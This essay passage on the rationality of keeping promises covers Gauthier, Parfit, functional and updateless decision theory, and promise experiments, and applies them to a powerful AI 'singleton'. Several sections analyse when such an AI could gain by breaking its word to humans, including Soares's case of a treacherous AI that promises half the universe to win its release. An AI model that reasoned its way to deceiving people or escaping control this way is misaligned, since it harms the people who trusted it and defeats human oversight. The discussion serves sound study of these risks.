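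Edward McClennen reached a similar position by studying sequential choices. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want to do later and rejects any plan she would not then carry out, which is how the farmer ends up harvesting alone. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, as long as events go as she expected. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* compares this idea with Gauthier's. In resolute choice, the reason for acting comes from the plan, and the agent does not need to acquire a special disposition. But the theory too must explain why a plan should still guide someone who has already received all its benefits.

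### Drinking the toxin

Gregory Kavka published the best-known test of such explanations in 1983. In it, a wealthy scholar will deposit a million dollars in someone's bank account at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at telling what people intend. He does not care whether she drinks it, and nothing she does in the morning can affect the money.

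Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink the toxin, since by morning drinking it would bring only a day's illness. But if the person offered the money knows this at midnight, she cannot intend to drink the toxin and will not get the money. Gauthier thinks she should form the intention and drink. In his view it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Gauthier supports this with a comparison. Suppose she could convince the scholar only by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to deliver the toxin at eight. The million dollars would make this well worth doing. Deciding to drink the toxin would earn her the same money without the uncomfortable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too.

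The comparison shows that she has good reason to want her later conduct settled in advance, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to drink if she wakes up untied. The straps would leave her no choice at eight. If she had only decided the night before, she would still have to choose whether to drink, with the money already in the bank. Gauthier replies that without a reason to drink, she would have to get around her own rationality to get the money, and he takes this as evidence against any theory on which she has no such reason.

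The puzzle is a purer case than a promise because nobody loses anything if she pours the toxin away. If Gauthier is right about it, the reason to carry out an assurance does not come from the harm a breach would do to the other party. Even a singleton indifferent to humans could then have such a reason.

### Parfit's objections

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be rational to acquire a useful disposition but denies that it must then be rational to act on it. In one of his examples, two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim turns himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting the threats to stop. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut.

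If every act that comes from a rationally acquired disposition is rational, the victim should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit therefore changed the example. In the new version, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and ignoring threats has already saved the victim's life once, so acquiring the disposition has made his life go better overall. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should keep the coconut and die. The test in *Assure and Threaten* appears to give the same result if ignoring threats counts as a policy, because it too lets past benefits outweigh a present disaster.

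Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is useful to have it. But Parfit points out that Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping would then fail. Being trustworthy is useful while a person is negotiating an agreement, and it may be useful all the time if he is always negotiating a new agreement while carrying out an old one. But if he could break a promise secretly and swiftly, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. The farmer is in this position once his crops are in, and a singleton would not even need secrecy or speed. Gauthier could deny that anyone can count on keeping a breach secret, but Parfit notes that this would return him to the ancient claim that honesty is the best policy, and so to a reputational reason.

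MacIntosh finds the same problem inside Gauthier's theory and calls it the reversion problem. Before his neighbour helps him, the farmer does best to be disposed to help her in return, but once she has helped, he does best to be disposed to leave. If he should act on whichever disposition is best for him to adopt, he should then adopt the second and leave. His neighbour can foresee this, so she will not help him. Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, because others would know his commitments were empty.

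MacIntosh accepts this but thinks commitments will keep lapsing as long as the person's aims stay the same. He proposes that the person come to care more about keeping his promises than about what he originally wanted. Keeping a promise would then best satisfy his new desires. This solves the problem by turning Gauthier's promisor into someone who values keeping promises for its own sake.

Parfit's other main example, taken from Thomas Schelling, is meant to show how far Gauthier's view extends. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit then supposed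 that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from a state that is useful to be in, so Gauthier's view seems to make them rational.

This example is less damaging to the argument about assurances. The drug works without any deliberation about beating children or burning manuscripts, whereas the farmer cannot sincerely assure his neighbour of something unless he expects to do it. Gauthier's 1994 account also concerns ways of deliberating, and a drug that makes a man insane is not one of them. But Parfit has a more general point. The farmer got his neighbour's help because he intended to return it. Returning it is an unwelcome side effect of having had that intention, and on Parfit's view the farmer could expect to return the help while still judging it irrational to do so.

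Gauthier also argues that people do better if they accept his account of rationality. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. A demon might reward people for holding absurd beliefs about rationality, and Gauthier admits that the rewards would not make those beliefs true. Parfit also sees no problem with rational people sometimes doing worse than others, since a situation can reward almost any kind of irrationality.

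These objections defeat the simple principle that it is always rational to act on a useful disposition. They are weaker against the narrower idea that a person should carry out an assurance that got him what he wanted. Parfit grants that Gauthier's view has some appeal when applied to promises, because someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to remain so when it becomes a burden. But Parfit sees no such appeal in a threat-ignorer's sticking to a disposition that is about to kill him.

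### A good liar and a poor judge

Gauthier's argument begins with a farmer who lies badly and a neighbour who judges sincerity well. Gauthier acknowledges in a footnote that insincere assurances sometimes work, and he limits his argument to cases where a person can reasonably expect to do better by being sincere. He believes such cases are common enough to matter.

Suppose the farmer is an excellent liar and his neighbour is easily fooled. He can tell her he will help, get his harvest in and leave for Florida, as he planned all along. Nothing in Gauthier's account counts against this. An insincere assurance does not commit the farmer to anything, since he can give it while intending to leave. He chooses the best plan available to him, which now involves deceiving her.

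Gauthier's test is harder to apply if the farmer could have deceived her but gave a sincere assurance anyway. Gauthier sometimes describes the test as a comparison with having given no assurance. The farmer is better off than he would have been then, so he should help. But the more exact version compares his situation with having made no binding commitment, and when Gauthier applies it to threats, he counts a bluff as one of the alternatives. A successful bluff would have got the farmer his harvest without helping in return. On this reading, his sincere assurance was foolish and he should leave without helping. Gauthier did not have to choose between these readings, because he had set aside the cases in which deception works.

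Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other. In a reply to Parfit, he suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely might still outweigh the burden of keeping promises that one could have made insincerely. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if insincere promises work just as well. A clear conscience might be one, but Parfit doubts it would be enough and concludes that Gauthier needs his original claim.

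In the promise game, the reason to be a keeper weakens as promisors get better at deception. If the promisee trusts keepers 90% of the time and breakers 30% of the time, a keeper expects 5.4 and a breaker expects 3. If the promisor learns to lie well enough that she trusts breakers 60% of the time, a breaker expects 6, which is more than a keeper expects. The promisee may also realise that she cannot judge him and refuse to deal. The promisor would then gain by making himself easier to read. Whether humans could read an AI well enough is a separate empirical question.

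The promisee also needs more than the ability to detect lies. Parfit notes that someone who breaks an agreement may have sincerely meant to keep it when he made it, and he and MacIntosh think a rational promisor would change his mind once he has his 10. So the promisee needs to know both what the promisor intends when he speaks to her and how he will reason after she has performed. Functional decision theory starts from a predictor who can forecast that later reasoning.

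## Functional and updateless reasoning: keeping because one was predicted

A driver finds a man dying in the desert. She offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying when he says he will. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this problem, known as Parfit's hitchhiker, to argue for a new account of rational choice. They count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000, using dollars to stand for whatever the person cares about.

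The hitchhiker is in the same position as Gauthier's farmer. If he knows he would refuse to pay at the cash machine, he is lying when he says he will, and the driver will probably leave him. Suppose she also believes honest travellers 99% of the time, and count death as $0. A traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. One who would refuse can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000.

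At the cash machine, things look different. The causal decision theorist sees that paying now costs $1,000 and brings him nothing, so he refuses.

Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only that box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so learning that one had taken one box would be good news. But the hitchhiker at the cash machine already knows that he is safe. Learning that he had paid would tell him only that he was $1,000 poorer, so the evidential decision theorist also refuses to pay. Both theorists can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, and the driver usually leaves them there.

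### Two calculators with the same answer

Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a person and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. It makes little sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336.

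If the driver accurately understands how the hitchhiker reasons, her forecast and his later act are linked in a similar way. This link is a logical correlation, which means that the same or similar reasoning produces both, without his later act causing her forecast.

In functional decision theory, a correlation gives an agent no reason to act unless it depends on the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential decision theorist might give up smoking because it would be bad news about his arteries. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking keeps smoking, since the lesion does not depend on his reasoning. Similarly, a lender might trust everyone from a town where most people repay. Her forecasts could be quite accurate, but her trust gives a borrower no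 reason to repay, because he would still come from that town if he decided to default.

The three theories can be written as rules for choosing an act *a*. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *x* what the agent has observed, and E an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. Each rule selects the *a* that makes one of these averages highest:

- Evidential: E[*V* | *Obs* = *x*, *Act* = *a*]
- Causal: E[*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*]
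- Functional: E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

The word "do" means setting one item in a model of the world and changing only what depends on it. That item is the physical act in the causal rule and FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) in the functional rule, where FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of the agent's own decision procedure given probabilities *P*, a map *G* of what depends on what, and the observation *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a general method for drawing a *G* that includes logical correlations. Schwarz rejects the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, but states its central question this way: what would happen if the right choice according to the theory were this one?

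The other two rules hold fixed that the agent has seen *x*, whereas the functional rule uses *x* only to identify which output the agent is choosing. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker is choosing what his procedure does on reaching the city. If he imagines that it refuses, he also imagines that the driver probably foresaw this and left him in the desert. So even though he can see the city around him, he compares $989,010 for paying with $10,000 for refusing, and he pays. If he held his rescue fixed, he would refuse, as agents following the other two rules do.

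An updateless agent, whose reasoning is explained below, makes the same comparison:

| Decision theory | Value of paying | Value of refusing | At the cash machine | Average result from the desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses | $10,000 |
| Evidential | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses | $10,000 |
| Functional | $989,010 | $10,000 | Pays | $989,010 |
| Updateless | $989,010 | $10,000 | Pays | $989,010 |

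Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but this intuition is weak evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Yet most people think an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. They suggest that the hitchhiker may seem different because not paying would betray someone who saved his life. If so, the intuition may come from gratitude or respect for promises and have little to do with the driver's forecast.

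Defenders of this reasoning argue mainly that people who use it get more of what they want. Even a causal decision theorist who knew he was about to meet the driver would gladly bind himself to pay. They think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one were bound.

Parfit replied to Gauthier that a situation can reward almost any kind of irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. A predictor might give a fortune to people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and this would not make choosing that way rational. But they think such a predictor is unfair because it rewards a method of deciding. The driver cares only about whether the hitchhiker will pay, and not about his reasons for paying.

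The theory also offers an answer to MacIntosh's reversion problem, in which the farmer adopts a cooperative disposition to win his neighbour's help and drops it once his crops are in. A functional decision theorist works out whether to pay when he reaches the cash machine, rather than relying on a disposition he adopted earlier. The driver tried to forecast that reasoning, so if it included a clever argument for changing his mind, a good forecast would have included the argument too. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that he would not want to switch to causal reasoning even for a moment. They name Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the works that anticipated their theory.

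### Choosing as if the information had not arrived

Eight years earlier, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) took the perspective of an AI that knows its own program, *S*. The program takes in everything the AI remembers and senses and returns a decision. Wei Dai asks what would change if *S* returned a different decision for the same input. The effects may extend beyond what the AI itself does, because someone else may be running *S* or another program that always gives the same answers. The AI should therefore find every place where its answer matters and choose the answer that makes the whole history go best. For an AI in the hitchhiker's position, those places include the cash machine and the driver's forecast.

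The theory later became known as updateless decision theory. Updateless reasoning means choosing the policy that looked best before one learned what one now knows, and then following it. Wei Dai illustrates it with counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

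Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is never wrong. An agent whose policy is to pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse always ends with $100. The updateless agent therefore pays on heads, even though it knows it has lost the toss and will get nothing in return. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents refuse on heads but would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

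Gauthier would not go this far, because the agent who pays on heads ends up worse off than if it had made no commitment, and so fails his test. The same disagreement arises over the farmer's risky assurance. Gauthier's farmer could sincerely offer to return his neighbour's help only if he was lucky. An updateless farmer would return it even if he was unlucky, because that policy is worth 6.4 to him on average, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. A neighbour who could predict this could count on his help either way.

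Yudkowsky and Soares's functional rule gives the same answers in both cases, because it too doesn't hold the agent's observations fixed. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates the question of what someone should suppose when considering an act from the question of how choices made before receiving information should relate to choices made afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule gives a functional answer to the first question and a mostly updateless answer to the second. It isn't fully updateless because it chooses an output for one observation at a time, without comparing whole policies.

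Suppose the promisor in the promise game is an AI with two copies, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Both want the same thing. Each holds half of a key that it has promised to the promisee, and handing over each half lowers their shared payoff by 2. One half is useless to her without the other. She trusts the AI with probability 0.9 if she forecasts that both copies will hand over their halves, and 0.3 otherwise.

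Suppose the red copy expects the blue one to keep its half. If the red copy's procedure hands over a half on seeing a red room, the AI can expect 0.3 × (10 − 2), or 2.4. If it keeps the half, the AI can expect 0.3 × 10, or 3. The red copy therefore keeps its half, and the blue copy may reason in the same way. Each then chooses the best output for its own room, given what it expects in the other. But if both handed over their halves, the AI could expect 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. An updateless agent finds this better policy immediately because it compares whole policies, including the one in which both copies hand over their halves.

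Wei Dai's original theory had the same weakness. *UDT1.01* quotes his later admission that he had assumed good individual decisions would add up to the best overall strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample. In 2010 he proposed choosing the whole policy first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a calculation of the expected value of every possible policy *f*:

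EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

The sum covers every way *E* that the world might go. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives to *E* if it follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much it values *E*. The agent picks the policy with the highest total before it looks at its input, then does what that policy prescribes for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose whole policies, but they use the simpler rule because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The two approaches agree when a single promisor faces a single promisee.

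### How sensitive the forecast must be

Neither Wei Dai nor Yudkowsky and Soares give a general condition for keeping a promise. The one derived below uses only the comparison of policies that their theories share.

Let *a* be the promisee's chance of trusting the promisor if his policy is to keep the promise, and *b* her chance of trusting him if it is to break it. As before, trust brings him a gain *G* and he owes *c* of it. The policy of keeping earns him *a*(*G* − *c*) on average, and the policy of breaking earns him *bG*. Keeping is the better policy when

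*a*(*G* − *c*) > *bG*

Dividing both sides by *aG* and rearranging gives

1 − *b*/*a* > *c*/*G*

The left side is sensitivity, or how much the promisee's chance of trusting this promisor would differ if he were a breaker instead of a keeper. It is 0 if she would trust him equally often either way, and 1 if she would never trust him if he were a breaker. The right side is the share of his gain that he promised to hand over.

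In the promise game that share is 0.4. A promisee who trusts keepers 90% of the time and breakers 30% of the time has a sensitivity of about 0.67, so the promisor should keep his promise. If she is easier to fool and trusts breakers 80% of the time (*b* = 0.8), sensitivity falls to about 0.11. Keeping still earns 5.4, but breaking now earns 8 instead of 3, so by the same reasoning he should break his promise.

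This closely resembles the reputational condition, in which *d*, the weight on future dealings, had to be at least *c*/*G*. Here 1 − *b*/*a* replaces *d*. In both cases the promisor compares what he owes with the trust that a breaker forgoes, but under reputation he loses that trust after breaking his promise, while under prediction he would have been less likely to receive it at all.

The promisor's later power therefore affects the two conditions differently. A singleton's *d* is close to zero, but *a* and *b* describe how the promisee decided before the promisor gained power. If she was sensitive enough when she trusted it, the condition on *a* and *b* still holds after it becomes supreme.

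Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so a cautious promisee does not weaken the promisor's reason to pay. If she trusts keepers 9% of the time and breakers 3%, instead of 90% and 30%, he will make fewer deals, but he can still expect more from keeping (0.54) than from breaking (0.3).

Suppose the promisee judges keepers and breakers equally well. Her accuracy then has to exceed the following thresholds:

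| Share of the gain owed | Sensitivity must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the hitchhiker) | 0.001 | 50.03% |
| 40% (the promise game) | 0.4 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 90.9% |

The driver in the desert predicts far more accurately than she needs to. The payment is so small compared with what the hitchhiker gains that he would have a reason to pay even a driver who judged travellers only slightly better than a coin toss.

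Accuracy can mislead when the promisee does not judge promise-keepers and promise-breakers equally well. If nine people in ten keep their promises, a promisee who trusts everyone is right 90% of the time. Her sensitivity is still zero, so a promisor who understands this has no policy-level reason to pay her.

Small differences in a predictor's reliability can also reverse a functional decision theorist's choice. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish a secret unless her victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. A victim whose policy is to refuse loses money only when she wrongly predicts that he will pay. If she makes that mistake 0.09% of the time, refusing costs him $900 on average, less than the $1,000 payment, so he refuses even if the program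 is already running. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so he pays.

### Omicron and the rock marked "cooperate"

A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem only because an agent who would take it usually finds the other box empty. Soares illustrates this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* with a parable about Omicron, the predictor's little sister. Omicron fills both boxes whatever she expects the agent to do, so the functional decision theorist takes both. His restraint in Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't show that he is simply a cooperative person.

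Soares's other example is a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock will always cooperate, so a functional decision theorist betrays it. A promisee who trusts everyone is like this rock. If the promisor cares only about his own gain and nobody is watching, functional decision theory gives him no reason to pay her, however much the breach hurts her.

Soares allows one exception. Suppose only a tenth of the opponents an agent might meet are rocks. The others can predict the agent and cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with both them and a rock. Then it makes sense to cooperate with the rock.

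The exception applies in the promise game too. Suppose the promisor will meet one of ten promisees at random. One trusts everybody. The other nine can predict perfectly what he would do, and they refuse anyone who would cheat her. If he would pay all ten, he earns 6. If he would cheat her, the other nine turn him away and he earns 1 on average. He should therefore pay her, even if no one will ever find out. But if the other nine care only about whether he would pay them, he can pay them, cheat her and earn 6.4 on average. His reason to pay her therefore depends entirely on what the other promisees predict and care about.

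Soares applies the same reasoning to an AI that offers humans half the universe in return for its release. He imagines people who study the AI, understand only part of it and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. That chance of getting half the universe seems better than anything else they can expect, so they release it. But if they would have made the same guess about a treacherous AI, *a* and *b* are equal. The treacherous AI is released too, and ends up with twice as much. The AI would have a reason to keep its word only if people released a breaker less than half as often as a keeper.

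The spoken promise plays a small part here, which is to tell the promisee what to try to predict, such as how much the promisor will pay and when. A driver who could read the hitchhiker's reasoning well enough would not need him to say anything. If she predicted that he would pay only $600 of the $1,000 he promised, and would still have rescued him, her prediction would give him no reason to pay the other $400. If she would have taken any dying stranger to the city, he would have no reason of this kind to pay her anything, even if he had solemnly promised to.

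## Valuing the promise itself: what people and language models do unobserved

Some travellers would pay the driver even if she would have rescued anyone, simply because they had promised. Suppose the promisor in the promise game would give up as much as *h* to avoid breaking a promise. He keeps it when *h* is greater than *c*, the amount he owes. If *h* is 5, he pays the 4 he owes, even in secret and even to a promisee who trusts everybody.

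The condition for valuing the promise itself depends on the amount the promisor owes, whereas the conditions for reputation and prediction depended on the share of his gain that he owed. If trust brought him 1,000 and he owed 400, the share would still be 0.4, but a promisor with an *h* of 5 would break his promise. A singleton that owed humanity a large part of the universe would therefore have to care enormously about keeping its word, or care more the more it owed.

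### Promises to the dead

Suppose two castaways share a desert island. One is dying, and the other promises to plant a tree in his home village. The dying man believes him, and the survivor later gets home. Nobody else knows about the promise. Does the survivor still have to keep it? A deathbed promise with no witnesses raises the same question.

Philosophers have used such cases against act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, act utilitarians usually say that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints the promisee, makes people around the promisor trust him less, and weakens the practice of promising. None of this happens if the survivor forgets about the tree. If he could do slightly more good by spending the afternoon on something else, an act utilitarian has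 to say that he should. Critics find this hard to accept, because the promise still seems to count for something.

D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that if everyone knew everyone else to be an act utilitarian, a promise would give nobody a reason for trust, since each person would do whatever seemed best when the time came. Although these people care about everyone's welfare, they have much the same problem as Gauthier's farmer.

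Practice-based theories treat promising as a social institution with rules. John Rawls argued in 1971 that someone who has voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just institution must do his part in it, and that breaking a promise is a kind of free-riding. This covers the castaway, who used the institution when he gave his word, and would also cover a singleton that gained its freedom by promising. Thomas Scanlon objected that two strangers from different societies could surely bind themselves without sharing an institution of promising. In his example, they stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon at his feet, and agree to throw the weapons back. He also objected that a breach seems mainly to wrong the promisee, not everyone who relies on promises.

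Scanlon's own theory starts from a duty not to mislead people. If a promisor deliberately gives someone an assurance that she wants, he must do what he said unless she releases him. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts deathbed promises as a problem for such theories, because a dead promisee has no expectations to disappoint. The wording of Scanlon's principle arguably still covers these promises, since the promisor gave the assurance while she was alive and she can no longer release him. But it is harder to say whom he would harm by breaking his word.

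An older tradition explains this more easily. Aristotle thought that keeping agreements belongs to justice, and that a person who loves truth will be truthful even where nothing is at stake. Someone with these virtues would keep a promise even if the promisee had died and nobody was watching. Theories based on self-interest have the most trouble explaining this, particularly when the promisor has become supreme. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that even a successful usurper acts irrationally, because his example teaches others to overthrow him in turn. Most modern scholars find this unconvincing, and it wouldn't apply to a singleton, which would have no successors to fear.

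Apart from Hobbes's, these theories are mostly about what a promisor ought to do. A promisor whose *h* is zero could agree with Rawls or Scanlon about his obligations and still not care. We need experiments to find out whether people do care.

### When bad luck can hide a breach

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara play a trust game once. If the promisee declined to trust, each player got $5. If she trusted, the promisor could take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case she got $12 unless he rolled a 1. She learned what she had earned but not what he had chosen, so if she got nothing, she couldn't tell whether he had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

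In some sessions the promisor could first send the other player a written message. With messages, 67% of promisors chose to roll, compared with 44% without them. When the researchers raised the payment for declining to $7, the figures were 49% and 25%. Across both versions with messages, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. Part of this gap may come from sorting, since people who already meant to roll had less reason to avoid promising, but sorting can't easily explain why more people rolled when messages were possible.

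The die only partly hid a breach. At the rates above, a promisee who trusted and got nothing could infer a roughly 61% chance that the promisor had broken his word. But she could do nothing about it, so he had no obvious reputational reason to roll.

The published counts show that the promisor also had little reason to adopt a policy of keeping his word. Each promisor chose whether to roll before learning whether the promisee had trusted him. Among the 48 who promised, promisees trusted 30 of the 38 who chose to roll (79%) and eight of the ten who did not (80%). Sensitivity among people who promised was therefore about zero, and a promisor who compared policies would have done better to promise and then break his word. Ten breakers is a small number, and promisors may have overestimated how well a stranger could judge them from a note. Still, these figures suggest that most of them did not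 keep their promises because a promisee had read them correctly.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt. If the promisor thinks the promisee sees a probability *t* that he will roll, he thinks she expects 10*t* dollars on average, and he feels guilty in proportion to that amount if he leaves her with nothing. Someone who feels each dollar of her disappointment as a 50-cent loss would give up the $4 when *t* is above 0.8. On this account, a promise works by raising her expectations and so his estimate of *t*. In the $5 version with messages, promisors who rolled estimated that promisees, on average, put the chance of rolling at 73%, compared with an estimate of 45% among promisors who didn't roll.

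But the link could run the other way. Someone who means to roll may assume that others would expect it. And if people simply dislike breaking their word, a promise would raise both the promisee's expectations and the promisor's willingness to roll, without one causing the other.

### Keeping one's own promise and someone else's

To separate these explanations, Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) paired some people with a partner who had received a promise from someone else. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds, and no two of them met more than once. In each round, students exchanged short messages in pairs, and most promised to roll. The computer then picked one member of each pair to make the same choice as in the earlier experiment, with euros instead of dollars. It also gave half of these deciders a new partner, whose earlier messages they could read. The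 partners never learned whether they had been switched or what the decider had chosen.

A new partner who had received a promise from somebody else had much the same expectations as an old one. If people roll to avoid disappointing expectations, a switch should make no difference. It made a large one:

| Share choosing to roll | Original partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
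|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

The deciders understood what their new partners expected. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who had promised put their partner's confidence at 0.80 if they kept the same partner and at 0.76 if they switched to one who had received a promise from someone else, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet they were 19 percentage points more likely to roll for the person they had made a promise to. The table also shows that the effect was limited. More than half would have rolled for a stranger they had promised nothing, and more than a quarter broke their own promise to save €4.

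Vanberg's game also removes the ordinary policy-level reason to keep a promise. The partner had no decision to make, so no prediction of the decider's conduct could help him get his €14. An updateless reasoner might look for a reason by considering the choice from before the computer assigned the roles. Rolling costs the decider €4, and a partner's roll is worth €10 on average to the person receiving it. If each student is equally likely to be in either position, a policy of rolling pays when it makes the other person more than 40 percentage points likelier to roll, because the two reason similarly. But that reason would apply almost as well to a new partner as to an old one, and students treated the two very differently.

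Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, changed the chance of a partner switch from 50% to either 25% or 75%, which shifts what partners expect. Their main results agreed with Vanberg's. But Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, argue that Vanberg's students were making informal agreements, since each promised something to the other. A one-way promise may work differently, and the singleton's promise to humans could be of either kind.

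Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, kept the original pairs together and varied only what the promisee expected. After the promisee had decided to trust, both players learned whether the promisor had a 5/6 or a 1/6 chance of being able to pay her anything. The promisor then found out whether he could pay. Promisors who could pay had all made the same promise, but some faced a promisee with good reason to expect money and others faced one with little. They gave more when the promisee expected more. In a model that the researchers fitted to each person's choices, slightly less than half of the subjects were unaffected by guilt about disappointing the promisee.

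This need not contradict Vanberg. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people mind disappointing an expectation mainly when their own promise supports it, and in Vanberg's experiment the new partner's expectation came from someone else's promise. In Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, though, the promisee learned at the end whether payment had been possible, so she could recognise a breach. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) reports three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that does not depend on what the promisee expects.

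People seem to feel bound by a promise only when the promisee knows about it. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, had people write promises but delivered only some of them, and the undelivered ones had no effect on what their writers did. This counts against the idea that people keep promises just to make their actions match their words.

In a second experiment, some promises reached the promisee only after she had decided whether to trust the promisor. A late promise cannot have won her trust, so it gives the promisor no policy-level reason to keep it. Late promises still affected behaviour, but less than ones that arrived in time. Some of a promise's force may therefore depend on its chance to influence the promisee. Someone who reasoned about policies would care about that chance, but so would someone who was grateful for being trusted.

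None of these promisors was entirely unobserved, because the researchers could have looked up what each of them did. *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation* (Deck, Servátka and Tucker, 2013) tested whether this matters by using a double-blind procedure, which stops even the experimenters from linking a choice to a person. Messages did not increase cooperation under either this procedure or the ordinary one, and anonymity made no difference to overall cooperation. An earlier version, *Do People Keep Socially Unverifiable Promises?* (2011), attributes the result partly to how many people cooperated anyway, which left little room for messages to increase cooperation. Some promisors may therefore still have kept their word to impress the researchers.

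### Honour as an inherited shortcut

If Anyone Builds It offers an evolutionary explanation for such behaviour. The benefit of a good reputation lies far in the future, and natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep their word only when their reputation was at stake. An instinctive dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily and worked well enough most of the time. On this account, a castaway who plants the tree is following a feeling that usually protects a reputation, even though he has no reputation to protect.

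The feeling can be so strong that some people have chosen to die rather than live with dishonour, but it doesn't always extend to strangers or machines. According to the essay, promises appear in nearly every known culture, but keeping deals with strangers and foreigners is less widespread. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some people treated this as an ordinary technique, with no intention of paying. The essay objects to this and argues that people should keep their promises to AIs.

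The evolutionary account is plausible, but the experiments do little to confirm it, since the students may have learned to value their word from parents and teachers. Reputation may also be only part of the explanation. If people can read one another's characters even moderately well, as Gauthier assumed, a visible dislike of cheating would have helped a person gain trust in the first place. Honour would then be a crude substitute for policy-level reasoning as well as for calculating reputation.

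Whichever origin is right, the essay concludes that an AI need not share the feeling. An AI can keep promises when this benefits it without having anything like honour, just as it can seek out useful information without anything like human curiosity. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its output, and the essay argues that this process is unlikely to find the same shortcut evolution did. Even training on examples of kept deals might leave an AI with a preference only loosely related to keeping promises, much as the human taste for ice cream is only loosely related to having children, which is what evolution selected for.

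On the other hand, language models learn from human writing. People who feel bound by their promises wrote much of it, and it includes praise for those who kept their word when they could have broken it unseen. To continue such text well, a model has to learn when an honourable person would keep a promise, even with nothing to gain. Developers can then reward the model for behaving the same way. Imitation might give a model the human shortcut of valuing the promise itself, without the evolutionary history that produced it.

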